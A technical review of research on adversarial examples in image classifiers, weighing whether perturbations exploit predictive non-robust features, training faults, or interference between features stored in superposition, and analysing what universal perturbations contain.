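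Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, object that these proofs cannot explain trained networks, whose weights are not random. They prove that trained two-layer networks have a universal adversarial perturbation when the data form k clusters in d dimensions, each cluster has one of two labels, and the cluster centres are far apart and nearly orthogonal. An accurate and robust network exists for such data, with one neuron for each cluster that responds only to inputs near that cluster. Training finds a different network, at least in the idealised case of infinitely small steps. This network is also accurate on new inputs, but near any given input it is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters at once.

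Suppose there are 100 orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions, each at distance 100 from the origin. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so an input at a centre can move by up to about 71 without changing the output of a classifier that picks the nearest centre. A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the centres, added for one label and subtracted for the other, is just as accurate, but a change of length 10 flips its output. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained network is as vulnerable to such changes as this linear classifier, up to a constant factor.

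The perturbation that does the damage is that same signed sum of centres, scaled down:

$$z \;=\; \eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\, \mu_j$$

Here μ_j is the centre of cluster j, y_j is its label (+1 or −1) and η sets the size of z. Subtracting z fools the network on nearly every input with label +1, and adding it does the same for label −1. The same z also works on every network that this kind of training could converge to.

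This result can be read as supporting either side. The signed sum predicts the label of almost every new input, and a small change reverses it, so it is a useful non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. But the network did not have to rely on it, because an equally accurate network without this weakness exists, though training does not find it. Universality and transfer, which look like signs of a feature, here accompany a fault of training that could be avoided without losing accuracy. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, avoid this fault on the same kind of data by replacing the function that each neuron applies to its input. Ordinary training then gives a network that is both accurate and robust.

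### Other ways to learn from wrong labels

Other critics questioned whether the second network in the wrong-label experiments learns from fragile features. Goh worried that robust cues had leaked into the random-class dataset.

To measure this, Goh took a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10 and kept only its ten features, one weighted sum of pixels for each class. He trained a new linear classifier on only these ten features, using the attacked images and their wrong labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-class dataset, where guessing would give 10%. Goh compares this with a full network's 88%, but the final paper by Ilyas and colleagues gives 63.3% for CIFAR-10, and the leak is a larger share of that. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, because more complicated robust features could also leak.

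The same test gave 6.8%, worse than guessing, with the fixed-class dataset, whose robust cues are misleading. Goh concludes that fragile features plausibly account for most of the 44% accuracy on that dataset. Engstrom and colleagues reply that leakage was one of their main reasons for building it, so the objection limits what the random-class result can prove but does not refute the main claim.

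A more basic objection came from the first author of the work on text triggers. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a network to learn from wrong labels without perturbing any images:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it reaches 63.1% on the test photographs.
2. Replace the labels of all 50,000 training images with this network's answers.
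3. Throw away every image that it got right, which leaves 18,768 images with wrong labels.
4. Train a new network on these alone.

The new network classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

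Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which one network learns from another network's outputs. The labels come from a trained network, so they pass on some of what it has learned, even when every label is wrong. In his view the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case, and learning from errors does not require adversarial perturbations. He also shows that distillation can work where there is nothing real to learn. He gave 32 random points in a square random labels, and a small network memorised them. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. (These were the points the first network had memorised, so the test measures how much it passed on and not accuracy on new data.)

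Engstrom and colleagues reply that they had this kind of distillation in mind. Their result holds when the second network has a different architecture, so that network cannot be copying weights and must be learning features. If those features were useless on new photographs, the second network would be useless too. They suggest that Wallace's half-trained network may have labelled anything on a green background "frog", including a horse in a field. A new network trained on those labels would learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. They also point out that a second network learns nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbed images, even though the labels match the first network's answers, so agreement with a trained network is not enough to teach a second network useful features.

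Another difference is that the labels in Wallace's experiments come from the first network, whereas those in the fixed-class dataset come from a simple rule (every dog becomes a "frog"). The fixed-class labels therefore carry no information about the first network, and anything the second network learns about real frogs has to come from the perturbations. Wallace's results show that features can be passed on without perturbations, but they don't offer another explanation of the fixed-class result.

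### Features that help with only one kind of training

So far, "useful" has meant useful for predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider this standard too weak, because even a meaningless backdoor pattern can predict a label. They count a feature as useful only if networks can learn from it under several kinds of training.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to produce similar activations for altered versions of the same image. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts of an image, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. They rebuilt each training set once from a robust network and once from a standard one, as in the robustified dataset and its control. They trained networks on these sets with all four methods,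 fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's activations, and tested it on ordinary photographs. They then divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original images, and scored each dataset by its lowest ratio across the four methods.

| Images rebuilt from | CIFAR-10, worst of four methods | Tiny-ImageNet, worst of four methods | Tiny-ImageNet, supervised training only |
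|---|---|---|---|
| A robust network | 0.791 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| A standard network | 0.307 | 0.134 | 0.645 |

The fragile features were fairly useful for supervised training but nearly useless for some of the other methods. This is what "not real features" in the title means. Li and colleagues accept that the patterns predict labels, but call them shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

Adversarial examples followed a similar pattern. They transferred well between supervised models with different architectures, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas a direct attack on the classification task lowered it to 0.8%. But a simplified version of the contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and Li and colleagues grant that the distinction is not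 absolute.

A defender of the feature view can accept all of these numbers. The images rebuilt from a standard network still look like ordinary photographs of something else, and the useful patterns are in the faint changes. A method that never uses labels may gain little from encoding these changes, and the linear classifier cannot use what the network has not encoded. A low score therefore shows that the method did not pick up the patterns, not that they fail to predict the label. Conversely, fragile patterns taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive training but only 18.7% with supervised training. Each kind of training seems to have its own fragile patterns, so the patterns a network learns depend on its task as well as its data.

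Li and colleagues also attacked networks trained on robustified images, using AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than Ilyas and colleagues used. With supervised training, 18.9% of answers were still correct after changes of Euclidean length 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. With contrastive training on images rebuilt from another robust network, only 0.2% were still correct after changes of 4/255 per pixel. Li and colleagues infer that robust features are not enough to make a model robust, and that some of the weakness must lie in the model itself.

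### Measuring how many attacks are bugs

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, it matters how common each one is. Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's retrained copies into a measure. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the probabilities that the copies give to each class. Then they calculated how far an attack moves this average:

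$$JS_\Delta \;=\; \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

Here f̃ is the average output of the copies, x is the original image and x_adv is the attacked one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the original class y and those of the target class t. A value of 1 means the attack changes the copies' output as much as replacing a real dog image with a real frog image would. A value near 0 means their output hardly changes, so the attack exploits a bug in one network.

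The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that fall below each of three cut-offs. Strength is the largest change allowed per pixel.

| Network | Strength | Below 0.10 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.01 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1/255 | 64.3% | 51.4% | 23.1% | 66.5% |
| | 3/255 | 39.6% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| | 5/255 | 14.5% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
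| | 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | 5/255 | 42.8% | 29.8% | 9.0% | 78.8% |
| | 8/255 | 36.6% | 26.1% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| | 16/255 | 24.5% | 18.1% | 7.5% | 14.2% |
| | 32/255 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary training on robustified images | 3/255 | 40.3% | 27.8% | 8.3% | 42.2% |
| | 5/255 | 30.9% | 22.6% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| | 8/255 | 9.6% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Very weak attacks on an ordinary network often exploit bugs, but almost none do at 8/255, a common strength in this research. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than manipulating a feature, but that attacks allowed a large enough change will mostly manipulate features. The exact shares depend heavily on the cut-off. At the weakest setting, bugs make up between 23% and 64% of the successes, and Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and features probably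 lie on a continuous spectrum. The measure also assumes that copies of the network trained from different starting weights have only real features in common. If the copies share a fault, for example because similar features interfere with one another in every copy, the measure will count that fault as a feature.

Crawford and colleagues ran a separate test that does not depend on how the copies respond. The network was trained on images that were randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and slightly recoloured, which encourages it to use patterns that survive such changes. When the researchers applied the same transformations to attacked images, 95.1% of the ordinary attacks kept their target label, compared with 3.9% of the attacks made with Nakkiran's method. Of the images attacked with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% went back to their true label. The ordinary attacks therefore behave like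 the patterns that the network learned from photographs, while the non-transferable ones depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. It cut the share of attacks below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5% at strength 1/255, and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it did not make the fragile features harder to manipulate. The average change needed had a Euclidean length of 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

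Crawford and colleagues used the same measure to answer Li and colleagues about robustified images. They confirmed that training on such images is a poor substitute for adversarial training. At 8/255, accuracy under attack was 61.6% with adversarial training but 2.0% with ordinary training on a robustified dataset. If bugs caused this gap, most successful attacks on the network trained on robustified images should barely move the copies, but only 9.6% fell below even the loosest cut-off. When Crawford and colleagues used that network to rebuild the dataset again, the new images looked much more like those made from an ordinary network than like those made from a robust one. The network was using fragile features, although its training images were supposed to contain only robust ones.

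Their explanation is that robust features can themselves be made up of many useful fragile ones, so a dataset cannot control which of them a network will use. This defends the feature view against the objection that some unknown weakness of the model explains the gap. It also means that Ilyas and colleagues did not fully remove the fragile features from their robustified images, so the partial robustness of networks trained on those images is weaker evidence than the wrong-label experiments about what causes adversarial examples.

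## The view that perturbations exploit interference between stored features

If every copy of a network shared a fault, attacks on it would transfer between the copies, so the fault would look much like a feature. Interference between stored features may be such a fault. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then recover the original. Each number stood for a feature of an imagined input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Each number was usually zero, just as most photographs contain no floppy ears.

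When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions could not all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activated others, an effect called interference. A network can tolerate interference because features that overlap are seldom active together.

Elhage and his co-authors noted that an attacker could exploit the overlaps between stored features. Without superposition, the recovered value of the first feature depends on that feature alone, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …) on the inputs. With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can change the recovered value through unrelated inputs. Unlike faults that come from memorising wrong labels, this vulnerability may not go away with more data, since superposition can be the best solution even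 with unlimited data.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. But they were "hesitant to speculate" about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store three features, "dog", "truck" and "ship". It gives dog the direction (1, 0), truck (0, 1) and ship (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. To find out how active feature j is, the network measures how far the layer's activations h extend along that feature's direction v_j. Stevinson and colleagues write this readout as

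$$v_j^\top h \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\big(v_j^\top v_i\big)$$

Here a_j is feature j's own activation. The sum adds the activation of every other feature, weighted by that feature's overlap with feature j. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Dog and truck do not overlap, but each has an overlap of 0.71 with ship.

A picture in which only the dog feature is active, at 0.5, gives readouts of 0.50 for dog, 0 for truck and 0.35 for ship. A network that picks the largest readout will classify it as "dog". If an attacker adds 0.25 of the truck feature, the dog readout stays at 0.50, the truck readout rises to 0.25, and the ship readout rises to 0.53. The network then classifies the picture as "ship", although it contains no ship and twice as much dog as truck. With a third dimension, all three directions could be at right angles. The attacker would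 then have to add more than 0.5 of the ship feature itself, and "ship" would arguably be the right answer.

In a larger layer the overlaps are smaller, but there are many more. Suppose 400 other features each have an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with the target. An attacker who shifts each one by 0.02, up or down to match the sign of its overlap, adds 400 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.8 to the target's readout. The change has a Euclidean length of 0.4, half the length needed to add 0.8 to the target feature directly.

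Ordinary inputs rarely cause harmful interference, because few features are active at once. Networks can also learn thresholds that ignore small readouts. Gorton and Lewis point out that these thresholds work only while the total interference stays small, and that an attacker can coordinate many small activations to exceed them. The false activations then pass to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit another set of overlaps.

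### A real model feature without the matching data feature

On this view, the ship direction is a real model feature, because the network computes with it and a real ship would activate it. But the perturbation need not contain the data feature for ships, since the attacker in the example added only the one for trucks.

Ilyas and colleagues hold that a feature's fragility depends on the pattern in the data and the size of the permitted change, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network stores the feature. On their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in one that does not.

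However, an efficient attack will usually also include some real evidence of the target feature. The best attack on a readout shifts each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, and the target's overlap with itself is 1. In the layer with 400 other features, the target's own feature would account for a fifth of the perturbation's squared length.

That fifth matters for the wrong-label experiments, in which networks trained on perturbed, mislabelled images learned to classify real photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this works because the perturbations are interfering combinations of useful circuits. But if a perturbation towards "ship" contained only truck patterns, the new network would learn to label trucks as ships, which would not help it recognise a real ship. Interference therefore can't explain the result unless it is mixed with real evidence.

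### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues, at Imperial College London, tested the mechanism on an artificial task. Each class has its own block of input numbers, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network must compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes before scoring each class. The researchers could recalculate the correct answer after any perturbation, which nobody can do with photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

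For a perturbation of limited length, they proved that the best way to raise the score of a target class t relative to a source class s is

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^\top\,(w_t - w_s)$$

W_e contains the weights that compress the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads the source and target classes. The attack changes each input number according to how far its stored direction points from the source towards the target. In the three-feature layer, an attack from dog to truck does not change ship, because ship's direction lies halfway between theirs. If the network had stored ship at (0.71, −0.71), the same attack would lower ship 1.4 times as much as it raised truck. Two networks can therefore store the same number of features in the same number of dimensions and still have different weaknesses.

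The formula does not contain the input x, so in this linear network, as with Goh's linear features, the same perturbation is best for every input of class s.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted attacks with attacks they found by following gradients. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about 0.

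This match is weaker evidence than it appears. In a linear network, the formula gives the gradient of the score difference, so a gradient search should produce the match with or without superposition. An independent replication found the same close match in networks with a dimension for every class, where the attacks failed. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora, 2026) also notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

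The experiments that varied the amount of crowding are more informative. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Size of layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Accuracy can still be below 100% because it also counts ordinary mistakes. The replication found the same decline as crowding increased, although some of its figures differed by more than 15 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. At least in this task, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

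### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the final classification. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects on classes other than the source and target.

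For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Some of the agreement in the narrowest layers is expected, because two numbers determine the scores of all ten classes. The researchers also made the side effects more predictable without a narrow layer by increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

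The width of the layer had almost no effect on how easy the networks were to fool. After adversarial changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. But accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity.

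But the same figures are evidence against a simple superposition account. The average overlap between class directions was about 0.6 in the narrowest layer and 0.12 in the widest, yet both networks were highly vulnerable. Overlap in the final layer seems to affect the form of an attack more than its chance of success. The underlying vulnerability could come from interference in earlier layers or from something other than superposition.

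Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is a sufficient cause of adversarial vulnerability, not a necessary one. They suggest it may be the main cause where capacity is limited and matter less elsewhere.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis go further and seriously consider whether superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. They tested whether changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. Their small networks stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions.

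To vary superposition, Gorton and Lewis changed how often features were active, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs with opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but Elhage and colleagues had shown that interference within such pairs causes little error. Activating one feature pushes its partner's output below zero, and the network sets negative outputs to zero.

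To vary robustness, Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. The resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training too, but needed attacks 80% as large as the input to eliminate superposition completely. Gorton and Lewis found that many of their robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, and they suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

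In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a method for setting the amount of superposition in an image classifier. They used versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. Because nobody can directly count the features in such a network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that those networks had less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis that would explain the result.

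Arora objects that this substitute measure has untested confounds. For example, adversarial training might make activations simpler, and simpler activations would be easier to rebuild whether or not their features overlap.

The autoencoders also gave a more direct sign of interference. In the last part of the network, images attacked in many small steps activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images, while a weaker, one-step attack produced almost no increase. We'd expect the larger increase if an attack works through many features at once, although other kinds of unfamiliar image might have a similar effect.

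In August 2026, Elimadi proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes networks drop fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. He used the same kind of small network with 100 features, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 to make them robust and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them fragile. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 fragile features. At two of those levels, a normally trained network dropped none.

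The experiment's design nearly guarantees its result. The network's loss is its squared reconstruction error, so an error proportional to a feature's size adds 900 times less to the loss for a fragile feature than for a robust one. The attacks were also several times larger than the highest value a fragile feature could have. Under such attacks, the network can ignore the fragile features with little increase in loss. Elimadi also used no class labels, so he could not test whether the features were useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. He calls his version of their distinction an approximation.

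If the explanation also holds for real networks, it weakens part of the causal argument. Adversarial training might make a network robust by removing fragile features, and reduce superposition only as a by-product. In that case, the fall in superposition that Gorton and Lewis observed would not show that superposition had caused the vulnerability. The two explanations are hard to separate even in Elimadi's networks, because the features the networks dropped also caused more harmful interference than those that remained.

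### Objections to the superposition account

The 2023 review that rated seven lines of evidence had already raised this kind of confounding as an objection to Elhage and colleagues' work. A network that stores more features may be more vulnerable simply because an attacker has more features to manipulate, an explanation compatible with the feature view.

The number of stored features can't fully explain vulnerability to attack in the artificial task used by Stevinson and colleagues. Their network with 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept 11.1% accuracy under attack, while the one with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2%, despite storing more classes. Nobody has made the equivalent comparison in a realistic classifier, which would require changing how crowded the features are while keeping the learned features the same.

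The reviewer also questioned the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of a layer's squared weights divided by its number of dimensions. In many networks, multiplying those weights by ten would multiply the measure by 100 without changing any classifications. A commenter replied that this can't happen in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, which use the same weights to compress the features and to recover them, so rescaling the weights would spoil the reconstruction. The reviewer accepted this, and both agreed that the measure does not apply to other kinds of network.

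The objection the reviewer considered most important was based on a 2022 finding that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers force features closer together, the superposition account seems to predict the opposite. Another commenter doubted this prediction, since two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition. The reviewer answered that a narrow layer must still carry more information per neuron.

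Neither side had measurements of superposition in the networks concerned, so the finding doesn't refute the account. But the finding does show that width is a poor guide to vulnerability, and so do the results for vision transformers, whose narrow and wide layers were almost equally easy to attack. The reviewer counted the superposition results as moderate evidence for the feature view. That seems too generous, because interference can change a network's answer without any evidence for the new answer. The commenter who doubted the prediction about narrow networks made a similar point, and thought superposition could explain why adversarial examples are both very common and bugs.

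### Fragile features as parts of meaningful ones

Another proposal is that the overlap is in the images themselves. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many fragile features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. Such a part looks meaningless alone and is easy for an attacker to alter, but in real photographs it appears with the larger pattern. They describe these features as entangled with robust ones, and contrast them with dataset artifacts unrelated to the visible object.

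To test this, they trained networks on perturbed images with wrong labels, so that only fragile features were useful. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the fragile features were unrelated artifacts, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

With randomly chosen wrong labels, the networks scored 21% to 23% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. When Springer and colleagues used a fixed swap of labels to rule out leaked robust cues, accuracy was only 11% to 14%. With the same control on nine ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%, the networks scored 22% to 24%. The ImageNet result is more convincing, especially since a network that had learned the visible objects under their swapped names should have scored below chance.

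The test assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate fragile features. Crawford and colleagues later found that a network trained on such images still used fragile features, so some could have survived the rebuilding and raised the scores. Their own explanation, that a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, is close to the entanglement hypothesis.

A perturbation should contain different patterns depending on whether it exploits entanglement or superposition. A perturbation towards "cat" that exploits entanglement might add the fine texture of whiskers, which really does accompany cats. If it works purely by interference, it might instead add traces of trucks and ships, which affect the cat readout only because of how this network stores them.

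## What universal perturbations of images contain

Ilyas and colleagues ran their wrong-label experiments with perturbations that were each fitted to a single image. A universal perturbation has to work on many different images. In experiments, universal perturbations control a network's output more completely than single-image ones, and some visibly resemble the class they push towards, but a new network learns much less about that class from them.

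### Directions shared by many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each perturbation by going through 10,000 training photographs one at a time. If the current perturbation did not fool the network on a photograph, they added the smallest change that would, then trimmed the total back to the permitted size. They did this for GoogLeNet and five other ImageNet classifiers, using the same size limit. The perturbations changed the predicted labels of 93.7% of new photographs for VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 78.3% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19. Even a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones.

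Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain universal perturbations geometrically. The smallest push that changes an image's label meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They collected these pushes for many photographs and found that most lie close to a small set of shared directions. This makes it much easier for one perturbation to cross the boundary near many images. In an image with 150,000 pixel values, a random perturbation typically has about 1/390 of its length along any given direction, compared with about a tenth along each of 100 directions if it is confined to them.

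On CaffeNet, a random perturbation about 4% as long as an average image changed the network's label for 10% of images. At the same length, a random mixture of the 100 main shared directions changed 38%, and the computed universal perturbation changed 85%.

The shared directions therefore explain part of the effect. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), concluded that the rest comes from the curvature of the boundaries between classes. Treating each boundary as flat gave perturbations that were too large, because the boundaries of deep networks face in more directions than there are classes. A flat boundary between two classes also limits what one perturbation can do, since a push that moves cats towards the boundary moves dogs away from it. If the boundary bends around an image, a sideways push in any direction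 can cross it.

Taking the distance from each image to its boundary as 1, they proved that a universal perturbation exists with a length of about

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

Here m is the number of shared directions along which the boundary bends around most images, and κ measures how sharply it bends. The theorem also predicts that almost any mixture of those directions will work as a universal perturbation. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the researchers estimated the directions from only 100 images, and random mixtures of them fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. By contrast, the boundary was almost flat along random directions.

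(Part of the reason for the shared geometry may lie in how classifiers end up after training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes an attack that exploits "neural collapse", in which the activations of all images in a class converge on the class average. One perturbation can then displace a wide range of images together.)

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these findings. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) takes the shared geometry as a sign that deep classifiers mainly exploit simple, brittle features of their datasets. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue that universal perturbations reach regions of image space about which the network has learned nothing. For contrast, they made patterns by selecting 5% of the pixels of a real photograph. When they pasted these patterns onto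 pictures of other classes, the network predicted the photograph's class about 60% as often as it did for real pictures of that class. Many of the patterns contained recognisable shapes.

The geometry is compatible with universal perturbations being either real features that models rely on or the result of a fault in training. In the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied, the same perturbation was both a predictive pattern and the result of an avoidable fault in training. To decide between the two explanations for real networks, we need to know what the perturbations contain.

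### Perturbations that outweigh the photograph

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave an ImageNet classifier three inputs: the photograph, the perturbation, and the sum of the two. The classifier produces 1,000 scores for each input, one per class. Zhang and colleagues calculated how closely the scores for the sum correlate with the scores for each part, and counted the part with the higher correlation as dominant.

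They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In one pair, the photographs' correlations with the sum were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases. When they instead added moderate random noise to a photograph, the photograph's correlation with the sum stayed at 0.91 and the noise had little influence.

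A universal perturbation towards "sea lion" gave the reverse result. The scores for the sum followed the perturbation's scores, and their correlation with the photograph's scores was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that "images behave like noise to them". A universal perturbation with no chosen target also dominated the photograph, though less strongly.

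Unlike universal perturbations, perturbations made for a single image produced scores on their own that were only weakly related to the scores for the perturbed image. The perturbed image's scores were still more strongly related to those of the original photograph, even though the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues infer that such a perturbation forms the features of the target class only in combination with its image.

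Some of this dominance is built into the search, which rewards a perturbation for producing "sea lion" on every background. The more informative finding is that the perturbation needs no background at all. (The main analysis uses one photograph and one target class, with further cases in a supplement.)

If photographs are only background noise to a universal perturbation, it should matter little which ones the attacker uses to compute it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet training images with image collections made for other purposes. Perturbations computed from Pascal VOC, an object-detection set, made VGG-16 assign 74.7% of ImageNet test photographs to the chosen class, averaged over eight classes. Photographs of places gave 73.4%, and ImageNet's own training images worked only slightly better. Blank white images and random noise worked less well, so the background must resemble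 a photograph in some respects.

In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) searched directly for a faint pattern whose effect on the network stays the same whatever photograph it is added to, without choosing a target class or using any labels. The network gave between 78% and 93% of perturbed photographs the label it gave the pattern alone. That label was "common iguana" for VGG-19, "sock" for VGG-16 and "theater curtain" for ResNet-152. In VGG-19's early layers, the activations for a perturbed photograph resembled those for the original photograph, but by the last layers they resembled those for the pattern alone.

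Universal perturbations look to people like regular textures with no meaning. Ye and colleagues regard them as properties of the network rather than the data, partly because an attacker can find them with any set of unlabelled photographs. Two of the four networks they examined kept the same dominant class when the photographs came from a different collection, while VGG-16 switched from "sock" to "church".

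Some methods compute universal perturbations without any photographs. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, calculated perturbations directly from a network's weights and fooled ImageNet networks on 34% to 51% of images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses the unfinished perturbation as a source of training samples, on the grounds that it already contains varied, meaningful patterns.

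None of these attacks shows that the patterns are absent from the data. The network's weights came from training on labelled photographs, so a pattern calculated from the weights could be one that the network learned from those photographs. "Common iguana" might dominate VGG-19's predictions because the pattern resembles an iguana's scales, or because of an accident in how the network processes textures. The network's response would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

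### Birds in the perturbation

Park and colleagues compared universal and ordinary perturbations more directly. They computed both kinds with the same gradient method and size limit, and aimed both at a chosen class, so that universality was the only difference. Most of their tests used a ResNet-18 network and ten broad classes, such as "bird" and "fungus", assembled from 60 ImageNet classes.

When magnified, the ordinary perturbations looked like noise, while the universal ones contained recognisable shapes, such as the heads of cats and dogs, the outlines of cars and a cluster of mushrooms. Park and colleagues tested whether these shapes cause the perturbations' effect. They cut 64 random square patches from a universal perturbation, scaled them to equal strength where necessary, and measured how often each patch alone produced the target class. The most successful patches were those in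 which the target class was easiest to recognise. The researchers judged this by eye, without a panel of viewers.

This is some evidence against a pure interference account, which does not explain why a perturbation towards "bird" would contain a bird's head. But the unrecognisable parts also contribute. In perturbations with a per-pixel limit, replacing the weakest patches with copies of the strongest made the whole perturbation less successful.

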